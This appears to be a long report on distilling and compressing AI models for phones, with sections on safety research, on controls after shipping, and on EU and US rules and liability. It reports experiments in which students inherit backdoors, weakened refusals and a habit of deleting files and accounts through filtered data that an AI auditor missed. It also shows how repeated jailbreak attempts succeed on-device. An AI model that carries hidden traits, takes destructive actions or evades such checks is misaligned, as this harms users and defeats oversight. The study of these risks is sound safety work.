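In later experiments, models have passed on more harmful traits than a preference for owls. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by adjusting its internal calculations. They had it answer up to 1,000 harmless questions, trained a student from the same base model on the answers, and tested both models on 100 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model answered unsafely.

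| Change to the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The share of the teacher's fault that the student inherits is the rise in the student's rate of that fault divided by the rise in the teacher's. For the strongest change to Qwen, the student's rate rose from 6 to 60 and the teacher's from 4 to 92, so the share is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61. The Llama student inherited little of the fault until its teacher was badly compromised, but a company can't assume that its own model will behave the same way.

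An assistant that can act in apps could inherit dangerous habits from its teacher, as well as dangerous answers. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), the teacher had learned to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The researchers had it write plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, then discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining plans still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

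Part of that increase came from the short, decisive style of the plans. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same format with reversible actions, reached 6.9%. In a more realistic test, where the model could investigate before acting, the biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control. Results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% on the first test. The students mostly obeyed when a prompt expressly forbade destruction.

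Deleting suspicious examples didn't solve the problem. Dang and colleagues had another model audit the filtered plans, and it removed only 1 of 1,200. They suspect the filter itself may carry information, because which prompts survive depends on the teacher's habits. An auditor checking plans one at a time can't see that pattern.

### Probabilities carry more than text

The type of distillation also affects which behaviours a student inherits. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Their teachers refused almost every request that contained certain common words. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary instructions refused about 1% of such requests on average. Students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities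 on those instructions refused 57.5%, though they had never seen an example of the backdoor. The smaller student was less affected, with a rate of 56.5% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model compared with 85.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a teacher to reproduce an arbitrary mathematical function and then distilled it on unrelated text. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, while one trained on the teacher's text learned only the format of the answers. Text can still pass on complicated traits if there is enough of it. In the same researchers' work, a teacher that answered in French after a woman's name passed the habit to a student trained on 4.5 million number sequences, without the use of probabilities.

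The extra information that makes a teacher's probabilities so useful for training can therefore include traits that nobody wants.

Choosing a teacher from another model family gives some protection against passing on hidden traits, but less than the first experiments suggested. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models. But Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, showed that more data can restore some of that transfer. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed every mention of the name from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the result. With 100,000 examples, the student ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

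Dong and colleagues also gave a teacher an "evil" instruction and trained students on numbers it wrote. These students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of open questions after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for control students. A safety check on a small pilot run could therefore miss most of the effect. The students were still about as likely to open with a refusal when asked for something harmful, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the change.

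### What ordinary distillation does to refusals

A student can lose safeguards even if its teacher has no hidden fault. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled models on harmless tasks. The students became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the template used to format the training prompts made this worse. This is probably because distillation rewards the student for answering like the teacher, and the teacher never needs to refuse harmless prompts.

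Including the teacher's refusals in the training data to preserve safety can instead make the distilled model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested this approach on three models and found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, succeeded more often afterwards. Training only on simple refusals made the two 8-billion-parameter models slightly safer than before distillation, but the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, was still less safe. Both methods also made all three models worse at school-level maths.

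*SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from a teacher model that the researchers had adjusted to refuse. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, which would make it useless as an assistant, but its students learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. The method therefore separates safety behaviour from excessive refusal, which a simple collection of refusals mixes together. A device maker would still have to check that it works on phone-sized models.

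A student distilled from a reasoning model may learn to copy the teacher's long solutions to problems without learning which ones to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the student refused. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. A refusal that depends on one sentence is probably easier to disrupt, but this comparison doesn't show that distillation caused the weakness, because the models differ in many other ways.

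The experiments above measured refusals, preferences and actions, which provide little evidence about honesty or calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Distillation could harm calibration because the student stores fewer facts than its teacher. Suppose the teacher answers a set of factual questions with 90% confidence and gets 90% right, while the student can store only half of the facts. If the student copies the teacher's wording, it will express 90% confidence and be right about half the time. A device maker can reduce this risk by testing which questions the student answers correctly and training it to express doubt about the others.

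### Refusals at lower precision

Quantization usually comes last, so it can undo safety training that worked at full precision. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The table covers the 45 quantized combinations. A "hidden" loss means that the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed roughly level or improved.

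| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Versions with a hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 4-bit (standard) | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The third column is based on an AI judge's labels and the last on a separate refusal score, so the two columns don't match exactly. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for rounding a model's weights based on sample text. One AWQ version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate 62 points lower than the original's but a text-quality score 8 points higher, so a company that checked only quality would have approved it.

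The table also shows that the number of bits alone doesn't determine the damage. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the size used on phones. At 4 bits, two of them changed in opposite directions:

- Kaya forced Qwen2.5-3B to begin its reply to a harmful request with a few compliant words. According to an AI judge, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% at 16 bits. Human labels suggested a larger increase.
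- Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It hadn't become better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, each as large as the real rounding errors. On average, these barely changed the models' behaviour. Reversing the sign of the real errors pushed behaviour the other way, and doubling them roughly doubled the change. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which differs with each method and model. Halving Llama's rounding errors left how well it predicted text almost unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was still 5.8 points lower than the original's.

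Studies disagree about whether compression weakens safety. Kadadekar found that an AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate about 23 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ version complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. They used different prompts and separately made versions, so both results could be right. In Kaya's tests, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts even at 8 bits, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. An auditor who looks at individual answers could mistake these changes for a loss of safety.

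Averages can also hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refuse safe requests. The average rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No model changed significantly at 8 bits.

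### Bias, factual errors and pruning

The evidence on bias is similarly mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization can increase stereotyping and unfair decisions, especially at low precision, but has less effect on toxic language. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 tests, found that quantization can increase or reduce bias. A company can't predict from either result whether its own model will become more or less biased.

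Factual errors are more predictable, because a compressed model stores less information. For example, the MMLU score of Apple's 2025 phone model fell by about three points after compression.

Pruning could remove safeguards too. If the sample text used to rank neurons contains few harmful requests, the neurons that help the model refuse them may look unimportant. A developer that prunes before post-training can teach refusals afterwards, so the loss is easier to fix than damage from quantization done after post-training.

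Kaya's simplest recommendation is to use 8 bits where memory allows, but an 8-bit model needs four times the memory of a 2-bit model, and few phones have that much to spare. Quantization-aware training may suit device makers better, since they can include harmful requests and good refusals in the training that adapts the model to rounding. Kaya didn't test models made this way, and Apple hasn't published refusal rates before and after compression.

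Kadadekar also developed a quick check that measures how much the wording of refusals has changed. It flagged all 10 versions with serious or near-serious hidden losses and marked 23 of the 45 as lower priority. He calibrated it on the same models, so another company would have to recalibrate it before using it. Separate safety models on the phone can catch some of the remaining failures.

### Does owning the teacher make the student safer?

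The usual argument for ownership is that a company can inspect its own teacher's data and training. Inspection helps find obvious problems, such as poisoned documents or missing safety examples. It is much less useful against the hidden traits described above, which passed through data that filters, classifiers and an AI auditor did not flag.

Hidden traits can be more likely to pass to the student when a company owns the teacher. The two models often share an origin (in 2025, Apple grew the teacher from a copy of the phone model), and the company has full access to the teacher's probabilities. These conditions help the student learn useful skills, but they also helped hidden traits pass in the experiments. If the company uses each generation to train the next, a trait could persist for years. In a small experiment, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) estimated that an internal trace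 of a harmless trait would keep about half its strength after 30 rounds of distillation. However, each round started from the same base model, which a real company would probably replace.

A frontier laboratory may be better placed than a phone maker to train a well-behaved teacher. It can afford specialist testers, and it sees how huge numbers of people try to misuse its models. A phone maker training its first large model has neither advantage. But the laboratory tests its own model, not the student, and often does so with server filters that the student won't have. A licensee that edits the teacher before distilling it, as Apple reportedly can with Gemini, also changes the model that the laboratory tested. Even if the teacher is safe, the student may not be, because ordinary distillation can weaken refusals.

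A company that distils another developer's open-weight model has the weights but often knows little about how the model was trained. It can test for known problems, but it can't try every possible backdoor trigger. The risk is greatest if the student starts from the same model family as the teacher and is trained to match the teacher's output probabilities, since transfer was strongest under those conditions in the experiments. Training a student from another family on the teacher's text should be safer, though the student would learn less efficiently.

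Unknown training data can also make the student look better than it is. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, then distilled it using unrelated instructions. A 0.6-billion-parameter student's score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, but stayed at 26.3% when the teacher hadn't been trained on the questions. The gain is about 10 questions, so chance may account for some of it. A company that owns its teacher can check whether the training data included test questions, which a licensee usually can't do.

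The clearest benefit of owning the teacher model is that when someone finds a fault, the owner can trace it to a stage of the teacher's training and correct it there. A licensee usually can't trace it that far back.

For the first release, a well-tested licensed teacher is probably a better starting point than an in-house model that has had little testing. Either way, the device maker has to test the compressed student itself, and a basic comparison takes little work. Kaya compared each quantized version with its original on 400 jailbreak prompts, which gave an uncertainty range of about 6 to 14 points for Llama's 10-point change. With 100 prompts, the uncertainty would be roughly twice as large. Finding failures that nobody has thought to test for takes more work, and a device maker would benefit from the laboratory's experience with this even if it trained the teacher itself.

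## Legal responsibility and control after the model has shipped

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually log requests, look for patterns of misuse, ban an abusive account and replace a faulty model within hours. A device maker loses most of these powers when the model runs on the user's phone.

A device maker doesn't see the prompts or answers when its model runs on the device, so it learns about faults only from its own tests or from users. If 100 million phones each answer 10 requests a day and one answer in 100,000 is seriously wrong, users get 10,000 bad answers a day. If they report one in 1,000 of those, the company gets 10 reports a day, enough to notice a problem. Misuse is much harder to detect from user reports, because people who misuse a model don't report themselves.

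An attacker can also retry a jailbreak prompt on a phone as often as he likes, using only time and battery. If the prompt works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A server operator could notice hundreds of similar prompts from one account and block it. However, the attacker gets only a small model's answer, which limits the harm he can do with it.

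Corrections to a shipped model also reach users slowly. If 80% of owners install an update in the first month, 20 million of the 100 million phones still run the faulty model, and some may be too old to get the update at all. Private Cloud Compute also prevents Apple from seeing much about the requests users send to its servers. But Apple can replace a server model for everyone at once, and it limits how many cloud requests each user can make in a day.

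### The controls that remain

Apple's main remaining control is a set of separate safety models. When an app sends a request to AFM 3 Core Advanced on a Mac, the operating system uses two processes, one for safety and one for the main model. Simon found that the safety process holds two models of 300 million parameters each, a safety classifier and an image guard. He infers from their names that they screen the request. The system log also lists a text sanitizer, a set of forbidden output tokens and settings for checking answers, but it isn't clear from the log which process uses them.

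The safety process takes up about 0.7 GiB, a third of the memory in use, but it lets Apple update the guards without changing the main model. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, Apple could send out a better guard instead of retraining and retesting a 20-billion-parameter model.

A guard of this kind checks requests on one device, so it can't detect that thousands of other people are trying the same trick. It also can't be too strict, because blocking one harmless request in 1,000 would cause a million mistaken refusals a day on the 100 million phones in the example. Apple says that it uses guard models for specific languages and that native speakers help refine its attempts to provoke bad answers. It hasn't published how many harmful requests the guards catch or how many harmless ones they block.

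Apple has also taken back some control from app developers. They could previously train their own adapters for the on-device model, but Apple ended this in its 2026 operating systems and kept adapters only for its own features. Simon assumes the reason is practical, because every model update would break existing adapters. The change also removes one way to train away the model's refusals. The disadvantage for developers is that they can neither tune the model nor keep an old version, and an operating-system update can change how their app behaves even if they haven't changed its code.

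Because the text stays on the device, someone can ask about an illness or a debt without any company recording the question. But this also means that no company, regulator or researcher can count how often the model gives dangerous advice on these subjects. A device maker could recover some oversight by letting users choose to send in bad answers, along with the model's version number.

### Which EU rules apply to a phone model

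The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into other products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that this threshold still applied in July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

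A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens, like Apple's 2025 phone model, takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is two and a half times the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so the Commission would normally treat it as a general-purpose model, even though it fits into less than 1 GB. A model of this size passes the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens.

Whether a model reaches the compute threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. In the Commission's examples, a 3.8-billion-parameter model falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion is above it. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a versatile model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

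The provider of a general-purpose model has five main duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request;
- give developers who build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if the company is based elsewhere.

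The summary could reveal which models a company distilled from. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains that providers must say whether they used synthetic data from other AI models, and name those models. If Apple trained its 2026 models on text generated by Gemini, its summary should name Gemini. It is less clear whether a company would have to disclose a teacher model that supplied only token probabilities.

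The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The 3-billion-parameter model is at about a fortieth of this threshold, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, at roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is also below it. Huawei's Pangu Ultra is just above it at 1.1 × 10²⁵, although the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A device maker can therefore train a capable medium-sized teacher without taking on the heavier duties, but would take them on if it trained a frontier teacher.

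Keeping the teacher inside the company may not avoid the rules. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act can cover models a company never releases. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Using the teacher to train the student might qualify, though the Commission doesn't give that example.

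The Commission has been able to enforce all these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For Apple, 3% of last year's revenue would be about $14 billion.

### How the Commission counts the teacher's computing

The Commission counts only the computing that directly updates the model's weights towards the 10²³ threshold. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it uses a wider count that includes most of the computing used to make the model more capable. The table applies the wider count to the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, each trained on 14 trillion tokens. It also includes a case in which the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text and the company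 keeps the best trillion.

| Computing | FLOP | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.5 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Producing the teacher's logits | 8.4 × 10²³ | Probably, though the Commission doesn't mention logits |
| Writing the private text | 6.0 × 10²³ | Yes, including the text the company discards |
| Training the teacher, if the student only learns from it | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
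| Training the teacher, if the company prunes it to make the student | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes, because the student reuses its weights |

Publicly accessible text written by a model doesn't count, since a developer often can't tell it from other public text. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count either.

With distillation, the student's total is at most 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. A student this small would hardly ever reach the threshold on its own. If Huawei instead pruned Pangu Ultra to 3 billion parameters, the small model would start with a count of 1.1 × 10²⁵, already over the threshold. A student distilled into new weights would start from zero, even though the two models could be equally capable.

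Owning the teacher adds a further complication, because the Commission could treat a student distilled from a company's own frontier model as a version of that model, with the same systemic-risk duties. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation and quantization as techniques that make it harder to distinguish one model from the next. If a separate company licenses the teacher and distils it, the student is more clearly a new model. The owner could argue that a student with its own full pre-training run is also a new model, and the guidelines allow both readings.

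### Changing another company's model

A device maker that adapts an open-weight model doesn't automatically become its provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the changes took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the limit is 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 4.7 trillion tokens of further training for a model of the same size. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens would use 0.07% of the original's computing.

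If the device maker can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. NVIDIA's work on cutting Llama 3.1 from 8 to 4.5 billion parameters, described earlier, took about 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in all, or about a quarter of the lower limit.

Under the one-third test for training compute, a company could prune an open model, quantize it to 2 bits and put it on millions of phones while the original developer remained the model's provider. But the legal principle behind the test is broader, because the Commission asks whether the changes significantly affect what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses. Quantization needs almost no training compute but can change how often a model refuses harmful requests by tens of percentage points, so a company that relied on the test alone would miss this effect.

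A device maker is the provider of a model that is built on its behalf and shipped under its own name. Apple would therefore be the provider of its phone models even if Google had built them for it. Google is the provider of the Gemini Nano model that Samsung uses, because Google developed it and supplies it as its own, but Samsung may be responsible for the AI system it builds around the model. If a supplier clearly excludes the EU from its licence and a device maker ships the model there anyway, the device maker becomes the provider.

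Developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold have lighter duties, but only if the licence is truly free. The Commission rejects licences that cap the number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does at 700 million. A device maker that distils an open model but keeps the student's weights private can't claim these lighter duties for the student.

### California and New York

The main US state laws set a much higher threshold for training compute. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Training the 3-billion-parameter model took about 1/400 of that compute.

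Both states place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The big device makers all have enough revenue, so whether the laws cover them depends on how much computing they use to train their models. Google very probably trains models above the threshold. Published figures put Huawei's and Xiaomi's large models 9 to 15 times below it. Apple hasn't disclosed the training compute of its 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell whether they exceed it. Microsoft's Phi Silica is far too small, so whether the laws cover Microsoft depends on its large models.

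New York nearly took a different approach to distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. At the chip rents assumed earlier, training the 3-billion-parameter student with logits from a 30-billion-parameter teacher would cost roughly $3–5 million. A frontier teacher has far more parameters, so using one throughout pre-training could easily have passed the limit, though using it only for a short final phase probably wouldn't have.

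New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's frontier AI law in March 2026 that dropped the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither New York's law nor California's now covers a small student model just because its teacher was a frontier model. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

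Both laws count the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, so a pruned frontier model would probably remain a frontier model, while a model distilled from it wouldn't, much as in the EU. A device maker that edits a licensed Gemini might still not count as a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing to train the model, and the device maker would have used only a little. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

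### Do compute thresholds make sense for distilled models?

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it. Distillation weakens that link, because a student gets part of its ability from a teacher whose training doesn't count toward the student's total. In the Qwen team's experiment, distillation beat reinforcement learning while using a tenth of the computing. A student that needs less text can also fall below the lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, about half that amount.

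The upper threshold, by contrast, can cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. A fixed threshold can therefore burden large models that are no longer exceptional and miss small ones that have become much better.

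Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that computing is a poor measure of ability but argue that the alternatives are worse. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but points out that it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Because they can estimate it before training starts, they know in advance which rules will apply. California's law directs officials, when they review the threshold each year, to prefer definitions that give developers this advance knowledge, are simple, and can be verified by outsiders.

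A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, adds that developers have to track their computing anyway to work out their energy use. It argues that benchmarks give too little legal certainty because models soon reach the top scores and new tests replace the old ones, but it still calls for a capability test as an optional alternative. It also refers to an exemption for "safely derived models" in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such an exemption makes sense only if someone tests the derived model, because compression and distillation can both weaken safeguards.

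The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A rule based on distillation would be hard to enforce, because an outsider often can't tell which teacher model a student model was distilled from, or how much of its training text came from other models.

Defenders of thresholds have the better case on catastrophic risks. Today's phone models are far less capable than the frontier models these laws were written for, and California's legislature acknowledged that it may need new rules if smaller models become dangerous. Thresholds are much less suitable for the ordinary harms of a phone model, such as wrong medical summaries or answers to harmful requests that the original model would have refused. These harms depend on how the company compressed the model and how many people use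 it, and testing the finished model would catch more of them at little cost.

### What the companies publish

Outsiders could apply the 10²³ test to Apple's 2025 phone model because Apple had published its size and the number of training tokens. They can't do the same for the 2026 models because Apple's overview omits the token counts. It does give the sizes of the on-device models, the types of training data and many ratings by human graders. For example, listeners gave the new voices of AFM 3 Core Advanced 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old ones. The overview also omits refusal rates and scores before and after compression, and Apple has not yet published the promised technical report.

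A model card is the page on which a developer normally describes a model, its uses and its limits. Simon found none for Core Advanced, so he compiled one from Apple's statements, his own measurements and inferences from both. A missing model card doesn't by itself break EU law. Apple has to give app developers information about the model's uses, design and training data, and the AI Office can ask for more, but Apple doesn't have to publish what it gives to either.

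Google has released the weights of Gemma 4, the basis for the next Gemini Nano, so anyone can test how Gemma refuses requests or handles different languages. Those tests don't cover any changes Google makes before it ships Gemini Nano. Microsoft documents what Phi Silica does but doesn't explain whether it was distilled from a larger model. An app developer choosing between the three can find out what each model is for, but has little information for comparing how safely they behave.

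### Who answers for a fault?

If a health app uses a phone's built-in model to summarise a message from a clinic, and the summary states the wrong dose of a medicine, the error could have several causes.

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The student learned a bad habit from its teacher | The teacher's provider, or the device maker by testing the student | The device maker |
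| Quantization made the model less accurate with numbers | The device maker | The device maker |
| An operating-system update changed the model's behaviour | The device maker | The device maker, or the app developer with an extra check |
| The app let the model calculate the dose | The app developer | The app developer |

Apple advises developers to use its on-device model for summaries but not for basic maths, and developers who ignore that advice have a weak defence. Even if they follow it, an update they can't refuse can still make the model's summaries less reliable, and they shouldn't be fully responsible for a model they don't control. They could at least check that every number in the summary also appears in the original message.

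The AI laws don't settle who must compensate a user harmed by a model. The Commission's guidelines expressly leave out liability. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that California's law doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models, whereas an earlier bill would have required them to take steps against misuse. An injured user has to rely on the law of contract, negligence and product liability.

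In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and it can make a manufacturer liable for a faulty component or for failing to supply a safety update. Under these rules, a finished model such as Gemini Nano looks like a component of the phone, so an injured Samsung user might have a claim against Google as well. An Apple user would find it harder to bring a claim against Google over a teacher model, because the teacher itself is not in the phone. The user would have to show that the fault came from the teacher and not from Apple's own training or compression, and only Apple and Google have the evidence. Apple may be able to recover money from Google under their contract, but the terms are secret.

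How a company describes its product can also change who is responsible. Mayer Brown explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI, a provider must meet the rules for high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude those uses. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, and the rules apply from December 2027. A device maker therefore has good reason to state clearly what its assistant isn't for. A developer who builds a recruitment app on the same model would then have to meet the high-risk rules instead of the device maker.

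Any of this is difficult to prove without a server log. By the time the user complains, the phone may have installed a new model that may answer the same prompt differently. A device maker could make such disputes much easier to resolve by keeping every version it has shipped and letting users save a prompt and its answer with the version number.
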